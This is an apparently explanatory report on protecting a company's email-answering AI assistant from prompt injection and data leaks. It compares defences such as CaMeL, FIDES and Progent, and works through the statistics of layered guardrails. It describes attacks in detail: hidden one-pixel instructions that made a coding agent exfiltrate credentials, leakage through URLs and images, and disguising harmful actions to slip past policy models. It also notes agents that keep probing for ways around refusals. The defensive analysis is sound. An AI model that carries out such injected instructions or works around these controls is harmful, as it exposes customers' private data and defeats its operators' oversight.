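Many blocked actions may not need a reviewer. Anthropic's coding agent receives the reason for a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Without such a limit, an agent may keep looking for a way around the control.

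In OpenAI's example, the automated reviewer refused 7 of 720 actions. The agent found an alternative in four cases and asked the user in the other three. Seven refusals are too few for a reliable estimate, but if the assistant found alternatives equally often, a person would need to review about 250 of its 590 false alarms a year. If nobody answered, about 250 tasks would go unfinished, twice what the availability target allows. If reviewers answered them all and wrongly refused 14.2%, about 36 tasks would remain unfinished.

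## Restricting what the agent can do, so that less depends on filters

The company's limits are one disclosure in 20,000 injection attempts and one in 1.2 million outgoing actions. Even OpenAI's reviewer for Codex missed 0.7% of synthetic injections, which is 140 times the first limit, and a better filter alone is unlikely to close that gap. Designers therefore also reduce the opportunities for disclosure by fixing in code what the agent may read and where it may send data.

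Removing an opportunity for attack also tends to keep working as attackers improve. A stronger attacking model may write more persuasive emails, but it can't make the assistant use a tool the assistant doesn't have.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three, because it reads customer records, receives mail from strangers and sends replies. Removing any one would block this kind of theft.

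Blocking every route by which an agent can send data out is harder than it sounds. An agent can leak data by requesting a web address that contains it, by loading an image from such an address, or by showing the user a link to click. *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack in which the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page. Google's programming tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route used, according to Willison, but users who combine tools from different sources can open another.

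The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison (2025) points out in *New prompt injection papers* that prompt injection can do other, sometimes worse, damage when an agent has tools. For example, a hijacked assistant might delete a mailbox without sending data to anyone.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to cover that damage. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

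- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta adapted the rule from one for Google's Chromium browser, whose developers avoid writing code that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

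Meta gives the example of an email agent. Without A, the agent reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real mailbox. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only removing C suits the company's assistant, because it has to answer strangers' emails from private records.

Willison praised the rule, but he added to *New prompt injection papers* that Meta was wrong to mark every pair of properties in its diagram as "safe", because an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm without access to private data. He reports that Meta has since changed the label to "lower risk".

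Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. An assistant that reads only trusted mail can still send a file to the wrong customer. Human supervision can fail too. And because the rule applies to each session separately, an agent that keeps a memory can carry an injected instruction from one session into the next in a saved note.

### Limits on access and outgoing connections

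Least privilege is the security principle of giving a program only the access that its current job needs. The simplest version, which AWS and SANS staff recommend, is to run every query with the employee's own rights. This works only if the company has set everyone's permissions correctly and the assistant has no shared account with wider access. It should reduce the number of completed tasks only slightly, because the employee already had no right to the blocked records.

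Giving the assistant the same access rights as the employee it works for does little to limit the damage from injection. A customer service employee can probably open every customer's account, so a hijacked assistant can too. A narrower rule would let the assistant open only the account of the customer it is answering. Injections would succeed just as often, but each one could expose one customer instead of thousands.

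A default-deny rule for outgoing connections blocks every destination except those on a list. A network rule could stop the assistant from opening websites or loading images, and a mail rule could restrict each reply to the address in the customer's record. Data can then reach only the listed destinations, provided the list is right and software outside the model enforces it. The mail rule would inconvenience customers with unusual requests, such as one who writes from a new address or wants a statement sent to an accountant.

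Several tools enforce limits outside the model. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, which uses the operating system's kernel to block an agent's access to sensitive files from the moment it starts. In two other agent tools, users must turn on the sandbox themselves. The documentation for one of them, OpenClaw, warns that its sandbox is not a perfect security boundary.

### Separating the plan from untrusted content

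Access limits don't stop an injected instruction from influencing what the agent decides to do. The Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, was meant to prevent this by dividing the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them as named variables.

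Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a manager. The planner has the software store the emails in one variable, has the quarantined model summarise them in a second, and sends the second variable to the manager. An injected command in one of the emails can still corrupt the summary, but it can't add a recipient because the planner never reads it.

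*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter version in which the planner could pass variables along but had no quarantined model to read them. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks with injections hidden in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against the strict version. But average task completion without any attack dropped from 84.3% to 46.5%.

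Much of that loss comes from tasks that require reading before acting. For example, an agent told to book a meeting if someone has requested one by email must read the email before it can plan what to do. In AgentDojo, the plan depends on the data in this way for only 5% of the office tasks, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks. The assistant's owner would need to count how many of the assistant's own tasks are like this before estimating the loss.

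### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds checks on the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program, which an interpreter runs one step at a time. Every value carries a tag recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

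If an injected email caused the quarantined model to return an attacker's address in place of Ms Okafor's, the program would still try to send her payment history to that address. The policy would block this because the attacker is not among the people allowed to read it. This protection depends on correct tags, correct policies and a bug-free interpreter.

The policies matter at least as much as the separation of the two models. *The LLMbda Calculus*, a 2026 paper that proposes a rival design, reran CaMeL on MiMo-v2.5 with the policies switched off, and 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded. It found that with the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Two other attacks succeeded with the policies off because the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner therefore wrote a program that would carry out any instructions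 in the file, which gave control back to the attacker.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's original results, in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and processed nearly three times as much text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. The choice of model may explain the difference, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program before it has seen any data. The 77% came from o3, a reasoning model, whereas Ma and colleagues mostly used small, cheap models.

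For the same reason, CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that benchmark tools often lack one, and describes writing them as a small, one-time job for a developer.

### Information-flow control and FIDES

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to limit where the data may go. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES on this principle. One label records whether data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary.

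FIDES can apply two rules before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision rests on trusted data, and it may send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The first rule stops an injected email from triggering a payment. The second limits what an attacker can obtain even when an injection influences the agent.

A simple agent would become untrusted as soon as it read one outside email, and could then do very little. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data in variables and showing the planner everything else. When the planner needs information from the hidden text, the quarantined model can reply in a restricted form, such as yes or no to "does this email ask for a meeting?" A yes or no leaves an attacker very little room to give instructions, although the AgentDojo tests didn't include this restriction.

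The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables only, with policies | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

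With policies on, none of the agents let through an injection that broke the rules. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent when both had policies on. FIDES completed 34 points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Better models may recover some of that loss. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

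The test favoured FIDES in one respect. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an injection could appear. A company labelling its own mailbox has no list of the places where injections could appear.

The formal guarantee, known as explicit secrecy, covers only the direct flow of data, not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent sends one standard letter to customers who are behind on payments and a different one to everybody else, the choice of letter reveals who is behind. Twenty such either-or signals can distinguish more than a million possibilities, enough to identify a six-digit code. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee against inference too restrictive, because it would let the agent do hardly anything visible to outsiders after reading confidential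 data.

### Progent, where a model writes the policy

Writing policies for every kind of request takes a lot of work, so the Progent system has a language model write them. *CapLite* (2026) reports that the model generates a policy from the user's request, code checks every tool call against it, and the model can update the policy after each successful call. For "tell Ms Okafor when her refund went out", the policy might permit one email to her address. The check is deterministic, but an attacker may be able to get the model to write a looser policy.

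In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested that weakness. In their adaptive attack, they disguised the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the policy model would permit it. They ran Progent three times on parts of AgentDojo.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks that succeeded, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
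| Attacks that succeeded, chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that followed none of the office injections even with no defence. The disguise may also have made the injected instruction less forceful, so that the agent followed it less often. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one attack template on eight user tasks in each area. The rise in banking is larger than one standard deviation, although they dismiss it as within one. Their paper is not peer-reviewed, and their company builds security tools of this type.

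Ma and colleagues used a stronger attack on Progent. Their attacking model revised each injection over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases. The same method raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, a filter, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which restricts actions but relies partly on a language-model judge. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording alone can't defeat designs that track information flow, such as CaMeL, as long as the policies are correct.

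These results support restricting actions over filtering text, but 7.7% is still about 1,500 times the assistant's limit. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points in Ma and colleagues' tests, but by 18 in Narisetty and colleagues'. The 18-point drop was measured under attack, with a small model that also had to write the policies. Runs under attack are a poor setting for measuring completion because some AgentDojo injections overwrite information that the task needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to pay a bill whose contents the injection has replaced.

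### Vague requests

How well these defences work depends partly on how the user words the request. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify the whole action with requests that leave the action to outside content, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list". With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases for the specific requests and 87.5% for the open ones. With PIGuard in place, an adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% and 54.2% of cases, respectively. An injection in a to-do list can look like another item on the list, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions can easily miss it.

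No group exceeded 11% with Progent or DRIFT, largely because these systems often let the agent only read when the request doesn't name an action. Employees who use the assistant should therefore write "send Ms Okafor her refund date" instead of "do what this email asks". The second request would either fail or require a policy loose enough for an attacker to exploit.

### What still gets through

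These checks depend on correct policies and labels, and Narisetty and colleagues consider the initial labelling of data the least developed part of the designs. If an employee pastes text from a stranger's email into a request, that text looks trusted. They add that Microsoft's released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

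Attackers can also do harm through channels the agent is permitted to use. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to leak information through the program's behaviour, one of which used errors that the attacker deliberately triggered. None of these designs prevents an injected email from producing a misleading summary for an employee to act on. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems left much the same cases unsolved, including one in which the user tells the agent to make a payment by following a document. If the document is forged, the agent does what the user asked but pays the attacker.

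The rule that replies go only to the address on record has a similar weakness. An attacker who gets the assistant to change that address can then ask for the payment history and receive it without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the company would have to stop the assistant from changing addresses or require customers to log in to change them.

### How many agents work this way

Few products appear to restrict agents this tightly. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), an independent review from the second quarter of 2026, scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents. According to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, 98 of them had the lethal trifecta. Only 11% had strong defences as well as many points where an attacker could reach the agent (a large attack surface). Most of those were enterprise products that inherited access controls from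 an older platform.

The AIRQ researchers found independent verification for only 17% of the defences they credited. They accept only public evidence, so some of the other defences may work well. They also found that 38% of agents completed irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. By their estimate, sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, and isolation in a container or the cloud cuts it by about 6. Those factors compare risk scores, so the company can't divide its expected number of leaks by them.

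The review covers products, but a customer's settings can change the result. Help Net Security reports that a single platform's scores can differ more between configurations than scores differ between classes of agent. The company would therefore have to assess its assistant as configured, including any tools it had added.

### The assistant with fewer opportunities

Suppose the company redesigns the assistant so that in only 5% of tasks, or 6,000 a year, can it both read outside content and send to any address. In the rest, it either reads nothing from outsiders or can reply only to the address on record. If injection attempts fall on tasks at random, 50 of the 1,000 reach the unrestricted 5%. Dividing the allowance of 0.05 disclosures by 50 means the company can accept one success in 1,000 attempts instead of one in 20,000. This assumes that the other 950 attempts can't cause a serious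 disclosure.

Fixed rules also loosen the failure-rate limit for accidental disclosures. If they choose the recipient for 95% of outgoing actions, 3,000 of the 60,000 remain unrestricted. The limit for those is 0.05 ÷ 3,000, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is one accidental disclosure per 60,000 unrestricted actions. The rules also have to ensure that each record goes only to the address stored in it. If the assistant then opens the wrong Ms Okafor's account, it sends that customer her own payment history, which is confusing but doesn't reveal it to anyone else.

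The number of accidental disclosures may fall by a smaller proportion than the number of free actions. If the original assistant would have made 60 disclosures a year, spread evenly across its messages, the new rules would leave 3. But messages to unusual recipients probably account for more than their share of mistakes. If half the disclosures came from those 3,000 messages, 30 would remain, which is an error rate of 1%, or 600 times the relaxed limit.

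The restrictions also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. If the completion rate fell by 7 percentage points, the most that Progent lost in Ma and colleagues' tests, 8,400 tasks a year would go back to employees and the company would forgo $42,000 in savings. With a drop of 34 points, like that of FIDES on GPT-4o, it would forgo about $200,000. Both amounts are less than the $500,000 cost of one serious disclosure, but in either case the agent would leave far more than 120 tasks unfinished. The company would have to identify such tasks in advance and give them to employees from the start.

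Under Meta's rule, the open tasks need supervision. If they account for all 3,000 free messages, a reviewer would see about eight a day, few enough to read carefully.

The relaxed limit for attacks depends on attackers being unable to choose the open route. If they can, the requirement tightens again.

| Share of attempts that reach open tasks | Attempts a year | Acceptable success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
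| 5% | 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 200 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

At 100%, the redesign adds no protection against attacks. If the company relied on the relaxed limit of one in 1,000, it should expect one serious disclosure a year, which is 20 times its allowance.

An attacker could easily steer an email into an open task, where the assistant has the right to send anywhere. If the assistant gains that right whenever an email mentions an accountant, attackers will mention an accountant. The decision to open a task should therefore depend on something the sender can't influence, such as an instruction an employee gives before the assistant reads the email. Even then, a persistent attacker who sent 320 emails would get about 16 of them into open tasks by chance.

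## Dividing the remaining risk among layers of defence

With the restrictions in place, about 50 injection attempts a year reach the open tasks, where the assistant can both read outside content and send to any address. The company can allow at most one in 1,000 of those attempts to end in a serious disclosure. If the best guardrails it can buy each miss 10% of harmful actions, it needs several layers of them, so that data leaves only when every layer fails. It then has to control the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that every layer lets through.

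### Multiplying miss rates

If one layer misses 10% of harmful actions and a second misses 10% of those that get past the first, 1% get past both. A third such layer lowers the joint miss rate to 0.1%, which is the company's limit.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this argument to a proposed design for government chatbots. Based on published work, the paper estimates that an attack spread gradually over a conversation has a 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% chance of getting past four of the design's layers, and multiplies these to get a 0.045% chance of getting past all four. In a simulation, a slightly different set of four layers caught every gradual attack but missed 27.1% of attacks overall.

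Patil accepts that layers which all depend on understanding language may fail together, and puts their combined miss rate at 8.2% if the correlation is high. The combined rate can't be higher than 5%, because an attack has to get past every layer and the best one misses only 5%. The paper's own formula gives 4.3% for the same case.

### The formula for two layers

Multiplication is correct only if the second layer does as well on the actions that fooled the first as it does on all the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate for two layers that check the same input:

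p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The first term is the product of the miss rates. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the layers fail together than they would if their failures were independent.

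| Correlation | Joint miss rate, layers that each miss 10% | Joint miss rate, layers that each miss 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Layers with low miss rates are the most sensitive to correlation between their misses. If two layers each miss 1%, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the rate at which both miss.

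When two layers have different miss rates, the weaker one can also miss everything the stronger one misses even though the correlation between their misses is low. If one layer misses 1% and the other 10%, the correlation in that case is 0.30, the highest it can be with those rates.

In the browser-agent tests by Chen and colleagues, the filter cut first-attempt successes about threefold. If the filter and the agent had failed independently, the cut would have been 18-fold. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.26 between their failures, but this estimate is rough because only 14 attacks succeeded with the filter in place.

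Finding the joint miss rate of three or more layers requires measuring how often they all fail on the same action, because the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate it.

### Programs that failed together

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software reliable by running several separately written programs and accepting the majority answer. This assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 versions of one program written by students at two American universities. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th version.

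Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99% of tests. Yet in some tests, eight programs failed at once. If all 27 had failed independently in 1% of tests, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together even once in the million tests would have been about one in 5,000. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the study's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

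The students had worked separately, but they gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, had already modelled such coincident errors mathematically. Their model attributes the errors to some inputs being harder than others for everyone, which makes programs fail together even when their programmers never communicate.

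Suppose 80% of harmful actions are easy to recognise and a judge misses 2.5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and it misses 40%. Its overall miss rate is 10%. Two such judges would jointly miss:

0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25%

With two judges, the combined failure rate is more than three times the 1% predicted by multiplying their individual rates. Adding a third judge lowers it to 1.28%, which is still almost 13 times the company's limit. The only link between the judges is that the same actions are hard for all of them to assess.

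Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. They showed that using diverse methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* points out that, in theory, such programs can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. If the second layer in the example had the same two miss rates but a different 20% of actions were hard for it, the joint miss rate would be 0.44%, less than half the product of the two layers' overall miss rates.

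### Common causes

Layers can also fail together because one fault disables all of them. Reliability engineers allow for this with the beta factor (β), the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause affecting every layer. Adding layers can't reduce the joint miss rate below β times the miss rate of a single layer.

If each layer misses 10% of attacks and β is 10%, the combined miss rate cannot fall below 1%, ten times the company's limit. Patil assumes a β of up to 15% for *CivicShield*, based on the share of attack types in the paper's list that should work regardless of how a layer detects attacks. At 15%, the minimum would be 1.5%. To reach 0.1%, the company would need a β below 1%.

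The email assistant's layers could easily share such a common cause of failure. If every layer looks up the customer's address in the same database and an attacker has changed that address, every layer will approve the message.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers around an AI agent fail together. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should be blocked, 379 allowed and 180 given a warning. The harmful ones included sending data out, exposing passwords and deleting files. Yang tested five layers on every action: a set of rules and four language-model judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models).

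The rule layer compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. Because it relies on these patterns to recognise harmful text, it has a miss rate like any other filter.

| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate predicted by multiplying | Joint miss rate measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

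The first judge missed 59 harmful actions, and the second judge missed 29 of them. The second judge's miss rate was 10.5% overall, but 49% on the actions the combined system needed it to catch. The rules missed only 7 of the first judge's 59 misses, or 12%, about the same as their miss rate on all harmful actions.

Combining judges from different companies did not clearly help. When Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek, its failures correlated with those of the other four judges about as strongly as the Claude models' failures correlated with each other.

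### How many layers a combination is worth

To compare combinations, Yang calculates their "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, the formula gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. For the rules and one judge, it gives about 2.1. The second value is slightly above 2 because those two layers failed together a little less often than independent layers would, but with only seven joint misses, the difference could easily be due to chance.

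Layers that have the same miss rate and always fail together count as exactly one layer. If their miss rates differ, the minimum is higher than one, so a value such as 1.7 can describe layers whose failures are anywhere from fairly independent to completely overlapping. Yang therefore reports the minimum beside each value.

The number of equivalent layers doesn't measure how good the layers are. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the 87 harmful actions involving cloud services, databases and similar systems that its rules were not written for. It missed only about 6% in the other two sets of actions, but its developers had tuned it on one and added rules after finding gaps with the other. A layer that misses half of all harmful actions can at best halve the joint miss rate.

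Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the combination either. Yang added a package of cloud rules, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the new rules caught none of the harmful actions that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught nearly everything the new rules did. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own, caught a few that the judges had missed. A vendor's figure for a product on its own therefore does little to predict what the product would add to the other layers.

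### Scoring referrals to a person

Each layer could also refer an action to a person for review. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other judges referred between 2 and 17. Yang scored these referrals first as catches and then as misses, and the choice changed five conclusions.

| | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
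| Correlation between GPT-5.5 and the Claude judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions that GPT-5.5 caught and all three Claude judges missed | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when GPT-5.5 is paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5 every time. Pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.21 to 1.32 layers, so that scoring made adding a second company's model look more useful than it was.

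The right score depends on what the reviewers do, which Yang didn't test. Hossain and colleagues measured approval rates for harmful actions of 24.2% with the best prompt in their study and 55.0% with an ordinary one. If the reviewers approved the harmful actions referred to them at those rates, GPT-5.5's miss rate would be about 3.5% or 6%, respectively. The company should ask vendors how they count referrals before comparing their figures.

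### How far Yang's result reaches

The study is a preprint by a single author, who also developed the rule layer, and all three sets of actions came from the same project. Most of the harmful examples are commands and code, so a company running an email assistant can't assume the same percentages.

The finding that rules and judges fail separately is also less certain than the point estimates suggest. Yang tried to establish independence with a formal statistical test but could not. The test detected no correlation, but most pairs had too few joint misses to rule out a substantial one. On 558 risky code snippets from another research team, every layer missed at least 60%, and the overlap in misses between rules and judges was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

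The overlap between judges is better supported, because it persisted when Yang repeated the tests with fixed versions of the Claude models. Yang did this because the service had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5 with an older version, Opus 4.8. Individual miss rates changed, with Sonnet 4.6 missing 21 harmful actions where Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the first tests. But with referrals counted as misses, any two judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, while rules plus a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

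None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Only the judges would then be left to catch it, and their failures overlap.

### Layers under an adaptive attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use an adaptive attacker, though on a different problem. They tested seven defences against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce forbidden content. They gave an automated search the identity of each defence and used it to generate attacks for 100 harmful requests, in three runs. The models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, are small and old.

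When the search attacked each defence separately on Vicuna, it tended to succeed on the same requests. The correlation between pairs of defences, excluding the strongest defence, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, so much of the overlap came from some requests being easier than others to get past the model itself, rather than from blind spots shared by the defences. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Request difficulty accounted for 71% of the association on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2.

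These correlations can't be used in the two-layer formula, because the formula requires both layers to check the same text and the search wrote different text for each defence. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the defences on the same text, four of the seven blocked at most 30 of 800 attack prompts. Two of those four had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other, but only because neither blocked any prompts.

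They then attacked the defences in combination. The table shows the results for the six weaker defences on Vicuna.

| How the success rate was obtained | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Best single defence | 65% |
| Requests that had beaten all six defences in separate attacks | 47% |
| Attack on all six together | 57% |

Multiplying the six individual success rates would give only 14%, partly because it counts the model's own resistance six times. The 47% estimate corrects for this and for the overlap between defences, but it was still too low. On Llama-2 the gap was proportionally larger, with 1.3% predicted and 6.3% measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that estimates built from separate tests are a best case, because layers interact when combined. The interaction also affected harmless requests. All seven defences together refused 83% of them, compared with a predicted 60%.

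The seventh defence, a separate model trained to classify requests and answers, provided nearly all the protection, cutting the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. But a second kind of attack, in which a language model reworded each request, succeeded 19% of the time against the same defence while using about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. A joint miss rate calculated from the 3% would be far too low for the second attack.

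Attackers may also defeat layers one at a time, so adding layers doesn't guarantee that an attack becomes much harder.

### The assistant's layers

The company can use Yang's results to estimate the joint miss rate of different combinations of layers if each layer missed 10% of attacks. A combination equivalent to n independent layers would have a joint miss rate of 0.1ⁿ. The calculation assumes that each of the 50 attempts hijacks the agent and leads to one harmful action, and that the layers overlap as much on the company's mail as they did in Yang's tests.

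| Layers | Joint miss rate if referrals count as catches | Joint miss rate if referrals count as misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three judges from one company | 3.4% (1.47 layers) | 3.5% (1.46 layers) |
| Four judges | 1.6% (1.79 layers) | 2.2% (1.65 layers) |
| Rules and one judge | 0.7% to 1.6% (1.80 to 2.13 layers) | 0.8% to 1.4% (1.86 to 2.09 layers) |
| Rules and four judges | 0.56% (2.25 layers) | 0.17% (2.77 layers) |

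Only the three independent layers meet the limit of 0.05 serious disclosures a year. Three judges from one company would let through 1.7 a year, 34 times the limit. Replacing two of those judges with a set of rules would at least halve the joint miss rate, even though it leaves two layers instead of three.

The rules and four judges come closest to meeting the limit, at 0.17%, or 0.085 disclosures a year. But that estimate rests on only two harmful actions that all five layers missed, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02%, well within the limit, to 0.7%, seven times the limit. The less favourable estimate of 0.56% rests on the same two actions. Counting referrals as catches lowers each layer's miss rate, so the same joint misses are equivalent to fewer independent layers.

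The estimate also assumes that the rules suit the company's data. If the rules missed 52.9% of harmful messages, as Yang's did on unfamiliar actions, and the four judges jointly missed 2.2%, about 1.2% would get through. The company would do better with a rule that compares the account number in each attachment with the recipient's own record, regardless of the email's text. Yang tested only rules that match text, so it is not known how often this kind of rule would miss the same messages as a judge.

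For accidents, the required joint miss rate is slightly less strict. If the redesigned assistant would otherwise send 30 records a year to the wrong person, the layers can miss at most one in 600 of them, or 0.17%. The rules and four judges together would only just meet this limit, and only on the more favourable estimate.

When dividing the requirement among layers, the company should set each layer's miss rate as a share of the harmful actions that earlier layers missed. Multiplying these rates gives the correct joint miss rate whether or not failures are correlated. For example, if the rules missed 10% of harmful messages, a judge missed 10% of those, and a reviewer missed 10% of the remainder, together they would miss 0.1%.

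The evidence suggests that rules and a judge might meet their shares, but a reviewer probably wouldn't. At the 24.2% approval rate measured by Hossain and colleagues, the three layers would together miss 0.24% of attempts, or 0.12 disclosures a year. Messages that get past the rules and the judge may also be harder for a person to recognise than the ones in that study. To keep the joint miss rate within 0.1% with such a reviewer, the company would need rules and a judge that together missed no more than 0.41% of attempts. Alternatively, it could restrict the assistant further so that about 20 attempts a year reached the open tasks instead of 50.

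## Testing whether the defences meet the requirement

The redesigned assistant may allow at most one serious disclosure in 1,000 injection attempts on its open tasks, or one in 20,000 if attackers can direct every attempt at those tasks. The published miss rates come from other organisations' systems and data, so the company has to test its own assistant. Such a test can put an upper limit on the assistant's failure rate, but only for attacks like the ones the testers tried.

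### The rule of three

Suppose testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

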